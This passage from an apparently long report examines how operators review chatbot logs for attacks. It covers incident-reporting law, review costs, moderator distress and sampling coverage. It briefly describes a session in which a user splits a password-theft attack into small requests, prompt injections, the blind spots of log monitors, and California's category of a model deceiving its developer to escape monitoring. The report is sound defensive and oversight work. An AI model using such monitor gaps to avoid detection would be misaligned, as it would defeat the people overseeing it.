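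For most operators, data protection law matters more than AI law. The bookcase conversation exposed a customer's name, home address and telephone number. In the EU, the shop would normally have to notify the authority, and also the customer if the risk to her is high. The 72-hour deadline starts when the shop is reasonably certain there was a breach, which is another reason to do the second reading quickly. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the deadline and limit it to high-risk breaches, so operators should check the current text. Most US state laws wouldn't cover this case, because they list more sensitive items such as social security or bank account numbers. The sofa refund exposed nobody's data, so none of the four laws requires a report.

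The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A serious incident is one that leads, for example, to a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the voluntary code of practice that spells out this duty. Companies that sign the code report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They also have to give users and downstream companies, such as the shop, a clear way to report incidents to them. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems will matter in practice only when the postponed rules for those systems apply.

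California's law is narrower than its name for these incidents suggests. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to or theft or alteration of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without permission and resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident
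- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. GTG-1002 happened before the law took effect in January 2026, and it probably wouldn't have qualified anyway, since people approved the main steps and nobody has reported damage on that scale. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially.

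New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). As of late November 2026, no federal statute overrode such state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting state laws stand where they protect people more than the federal law would.

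## Costs, coverage and how to judge a review programme

The main cost of human log review is paying people to read. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour and takes three minutes to read an average conversation, each conversation costs $2.50 to review. The hourly rate is close to what OpenAI reportedly pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies, which is over $50 according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

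| Conversations read in a month | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | $75,000 |
| 1,000,000 (all traffic) | 50,000 | $2.5 million |

Reading all the traffic would take more than 300 full-time reviewers. A sample of 1,000 costs about as much as a part-time employee.

### Long agent sessions

A reviewer can check a short chat about delivery times in three minutes, but not a session in which the assistant uses tools to carry out a long task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a synthetic session of 72 messages in which a user leads an assistant into stealing a company's passwords through a series of small requests, with harmless ones in between. The assistant sends the passwords out only a few messages before the end, so a reviewer who stopped halfway would miss the most harmful step.

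If a long session takes 30 minutes to read, reading 1,000 of them costs $25,000. If only one conversation in 20 is a long session, the average reading time rises from 3 minutes to 4.35, and reading the monthly sample of 1,000 conversations costs about $3,600 instead of $2,500.

Recorded speech is slow to review too. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate that a trained rater needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute call with a voice assistant on eight aspects of quality. At that speed, three raters who each score the same 100 calls need about 35 hours in total. Looking for attacks may take more or less time than scoring quality.

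Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops also named "lengthy agentic tasks" as a strain on monitoring budgets. The assistant does most with its tools in these sessions, so it's better to read a smaller share of them than to leave them out of the sample. An operator can put them in their own stratum and weight the results to account for the lower sampling rate.

Long sessions can also make automated monitoring expensive. In a 72-message session, a live monitor that rereads the whole session after every message processes 1 + 2 + … + 72 = 2,628 messages. Doubling the length of the session roughly quadruples that total. Log review can avoid this because the session is already over and a model needs to read it only once.

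### What machine analysis costs

Clio's 2024 run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Tamkin and colleagues attribute $45 of this to summarising the conversations with a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, and less than $4 to naming and arranging the groups with a larger one. They assumed that conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, the word fragments providers charge for.

The same run can be cheaper now. Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026), a software vendor's guide, lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the summaries would cost $18 and the whole run about $21, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the rest. Using the older Haiku 4.5 for the summaries would raise the total to about $183.

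| Reader | Cost for 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Clio, 2024 prices | $49 |
| Clio's steps with Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | $21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reading each conversation once | $720 |
| People | $250,000 |

The figure for Opus 5.5 assumes that the model writes a verdict of only about 100 tokens. If it reasons at length first, its output could be ten or more times as long, which would raise the cost to at least $2,500. Finout also lists a 50% discount for work that can wait, as log review usually can.

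People then have to check whatever the model flags. Running Opus 5.5 on a month of the hypothetical traffic would cost $7,200. If its false-alarm rate were 4%, as it was on web pages, checking the false alarms would cost another $100,000.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look for misbehaviour by other models, focuses on models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, on the grounds that stronger ones are expensive to deploy. For this operator, a model's false alarm rate matters much more than its price. A model at twice the price would pay for itself if it cut false alarms from 4% to 3.5%, because people would have 5,000 fewer conversations to review, saving $12,500.

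### Training, management and support

Reading time is only part of the cost of a review team. The following monthly budget for 1,000 conversations uses assumed hours, which a real operator would replace with its own.

| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 1,000 conversations | 50 | $2,500 |
| Reading 40 seeded cases | 2 | $100 |
| Second reading of 100 conversations | 5 | $250 |
| Training and discussing difficult cases | 8 | $400 |
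| Breaks and support after disturbing material | 5 | $250 |
| Management and checking outside records | 10 | $500 |
| Total | 80 | $4,000 |

The extra tasks add 60% to the cost of reading. An operator that cut them would save $1,500 a month, but it would no longer know how many attacks its reviewers miss. It would also have to find people who need no training, and participants in NIST's workshop said that hiring experts and training existing staff are both difficult.

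### The strain on reviewers

The logs of a furniture shop's chatbot are mostly dull, but those of a general chatbot also contain abuse, threats and sexual violence. People who read such material for a living often report distress. There seem to be no studies of people who review logs for attacks, so the best evidence comes from content moderators, who decide what may stay on online platforms.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a survey of 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Of those surveyed, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content every day had more distress and more secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering) than those who saw it weekly or less.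 Scores were about the same whether moderators saw it weekly, monthly or less often.

A single survey can't show that the content caused the distress, and these moderators dealt with images and videos as well as text. But the result suggests a simple precaution, which is to share disturbing conversations among the team so that nobody reads them every day. Random audits already limit this exposure somewhat because most of the conversations in them are harmless, whereas a targeted search for violent or sexual jailbreaks concentrates the worst material in one queue.

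It's less clear how much support services help. Moderators who used their company's services had less secondary trauma but no less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure, so an operator should probably keep counselling separate from management. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved after the move.

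Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, which followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs. The company gave them paid time during shifts for training in coping with stress. Secondary trauma didn't rise significantly over their first 11 to 16 months in the job, although burnout increased slightly. The researchers all worked for TaskUs, there was no comparison group, and only 131 of the 311 moderators were still in the data at the last measurement. If those who suffered most had dropped out, the results would understate the harm.

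Poorly paid contractors have done similar work on text. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health* summarises a Time investigation into workers in Kenya who labelled disturbing passages for a ChatGPT filter and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. They said they read 150 to 250 passages a day and suffered lasting distress that the counselling on offer couldn't relieve. Their employer, Sama, said it expected about 70 passages per shift. At $2 an hour, the wages for reading 1,000 conversations would come to only $100, but that figure excludes the harm the workers described.

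### Coverage by size of campaign

Coverage is the share of all conversations that a person has read. An operator that reads 1,000 random conversations out of a million has a coverage of 0.1%, and its chance of reading any particular attack is also 0.1%. It is much more likely to notice a large campaign, because one conversation is enough to reveal it. If coverage is c and the campaign consists of m unflagged conversations, the chance of reading at least one of them is:

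1 − (1 − c)^m

| Attack conversations in the month | 1,000 read ($2,500) | 10,000 read ($25,000) | 30,000 read ($75,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The reviewer still has to recognise the attack. If reviewers miss 30% of the attacks they read, the operator can multiply c by 0.7. When they read 1,000 conversations, this lowers the chance of discovering a campaign of 100 from 9.5% to 6.8%, and a campaign of 3,000 from 95% to 88%.

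### How long discovery takes

If a campaign produces 50 unflagged attack conversations every month and coverage is 0.1%, reviewers will take about 20 months on average to read the first one. If they miss 30% of the attacks they read, the average detection delay rises to about 29 months. The delay varies widely. Even if reviewers recognise every attack they read, the chance of detecting the campaign within a year is only 45%, and 30% of such campaigns would still be undetected after two years.

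It can help to count the delay in conversations instead of months. At 0.1% coverage, an attacker completes an average of 1,000 attack conversations before reviewers read one, whether they take a weekend or several years. The refund campaign, at 60 conversations a month, would reach that number in about 17 months. The shop would have lost about €450,000 by then, based on 45 refunds a month averaging €600.

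Reviewers would have to read 2% of all traffic to find a campaign of 50 conversations a month within one month on average. That is 20,000 conversations a month, which costs $50,000, or about $71,000 if reviewers miss 30% of the attacks they read.

### Weekly or monthly reading

NIST lists the best cadence for monitoring as an open question, but for random audits it can mostly be answered with arithmetic. An operator that reads 250 conversations a week covers about as much as one that reads 1,000 at the end of each month. The schedules differ only in how long a conversation waits to be read, which averages three or four days with weekly reading and about 15 with monthly reading. Weekly reading therefore shortens an expected delay of 20 months by about 12 days.

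Weekly reading is still useful because logs may be deleted before a monthly review starts. If the operator keeps logs for only 30 days, a reviewer who starts on last month's sample in the second week of the new month will find part of it gone.

How often reviewers check matters much more for targeted searches. The shop's list of refunds paid with no return or approval grows by about 180 a month, 45 of them from the refund campaign. If reviewers check the list every week, they'll probably notice the campaign within a week, after at most about €6,300 in refunds. With a monthly check, the loss could reach €27,000. There are only about six matches a day, so a program could even send each one to a reviewer the same day.

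Neither schedule stops a fast attack. If someone runs a script that produces 500 attack conversations in a weekend, a sample of 1,000 conversations from that month has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and the attacker will have finished before anyone reads it. Only a control that acts during the conversation, such as the payment system's check for a return, could prevent the loss.

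### Where the next dollar should go

An operator with some money left could pay people to read more logs, have a model read all of them, or hire outsiders to attack the system. No published study seems to compare the three on the same traffic, so the operator has to choose using reasoning and evidence from related tasks.

Supporters of human reading can point out that only a random sample judged by people gives an estimate of missed attacks that doesn't depend on what another model fails to detect. People may also recognise kinds of attack that nobody has described yet. The first few thousand conversations are good value. If reviewers find no attacks, reading 2,000 conversations instead of 1,000 costs an extra $2,500 and lowers the upper bound on missed attacks from 3,000 to 1,500. Returns then diminish quickly, as going from 30,000 to 60,000 costs another $75,000 and lowers the bound only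 from 100 to 50.

Random reading is hard to defend as a way to catch attackers. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a missed attack, each find costs about $25,000. Reading the riskiest 1% of unflagged traffic lowers that to about $420, and using the list of irregular refunds lowers it to $10, or $50 if each refund took 15 minutes to check against the warehouse records. The case for more human reading is therefore strong when the operator has good leads or no estimate of the rate of missed attacks, and weak otherwise.

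The best argument for machine reading is that a model can read every conversation, so even a single attack has a good chance of being noticed the same day. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, a monitor that rated each of the assistant's actions in light of the earlier conversation caught 94% of attacks that a user had split into small requests and over 99% of prompt injections. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's and people's ratings of how concerning 200 conversations were, and the two rankings largely agreed (a correlation of 0.84).

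But those detection rates allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless sessions. In the invented traffic, people would have to read up to 100,000 conversations a month because of false alarms, at a cost of up to $250,000. When the same model was instructed to judge the intent behind all the messages instead of the assistant's actions, it could hardly distinguish sessions with successful injections from harmless ones. One model wrote all the synthetic sessions, and the attackers in them didn't adapt to the monitor.

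Low-cost summaries and groupings can also miss things. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude's summaries sometimes left out some of the user's requests in long conversations on several topics. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates a new group only when at least ten similar concerns have accumulated. This suits tracking customers' problems, but nine similar conversations from an attacker would not form a new group.

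The operator can avoid most of the expense by giving the model only the conversations that involve a refund or an outgoing email. If there are 50,000 of these in a month, Opus 5.5 could read them for about $360. At a false alarm rate of 4%, checking the false alarms would cost another $5,000.

Outside testers can find a weakness before it harms any customer, and without anyone reading customers' private chats. The operator can then use each successful attack as a seeded case. The cost depends on how well defended the system is. Anthropic's red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours to find one high-risk vulnerability in its newer classifiers, which at $50 an hour would come to about $87,000. Breaking an ordinary shop's AI assistant would probably take much less time, since participants in Gray Swan's competition succeeded against every model they attacked.

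But testers show only what an attacker could do, not whether somebody has already done it, how often, or which customers the shop should inform. Hiring them doesn't remove the strain of disturbing material either. *When Testing AI Tests Us* explains that red-teamers have to make the system produce harmful content themselves, then document it and start again.

For the furniture shop, the list of irregular refunds should come first, because it costs almost nothing and finds attacks that have already succeeded. A random audit of about 1,000 conversations a month is worth keeping as a check on the other methods, but not worth expanding much. The next few thousand dollars would probably do the most good paying for a model to read the conversations that involve money or personal data. Testers are most useful when the assistant gets a new tool or the shop has just fixed a weakness. A chatbot that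 can't pay refunds or send emails produces few irregular outcomes to search for, so its operator would have to rely more on model reading and testers.

### Questions to ask about a review programme

Many operators could truthfully say they "review logs regularly" even if they read only flagged conversations. A customer, auditor or regulator can learn more by asking five questions.

1. Which traffic do reviewers never see? The answer should give the share of conversations that fall under zero-retention contracts, that users have deleted, or that the operator leaves out because they are too long or in a language nobody on the team reads.
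2. How does the operator choose the conversations? "We read 10,000 a month" means little without this. If all 10,000 were flagged or suspicious, the operator can't estimate how many attacks it misses. For a random audit, it should be able to state each conversation's chance of selection.
3. What share of seeded cases do reviewers catch? The operator should give the number of cases as well as the percentage, and say whether they include kinds of attacks that the detector has missed. If it has never seeded a case, it doesn't know its reviewers' recall.
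4. What is the upper bound on missed attacks? An operator that answers "we found none" should be able to say how many random conversations it read and convert that into a bound with the rule of three. It should also correct the bound for the attacks that reviewers miss.
5. How long had each discovered campaign been running? The operator should count from the first attack conversation, not from the day an alarm went off. An average of nine days sounds good, but it leaves out every campaign that nobody has found yet.

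Suppose the operator in the invented example can't read 200,000 of its million monthly conversations. Each month it samples 1,000 of the remaining unflagged conversations at random. Over a year, its reviewers find no attacks in these samples and catch 16 of 20 seeded cases. The operator could report an upper bound of about 250 missed attacks a month in the traffic it can read, or about 360 if its reviewers' true recall is at the low end of the range consistent with the seeded result. It would also have to report that it doesn't know how many attacks it misses in the other 200,000 conversations.
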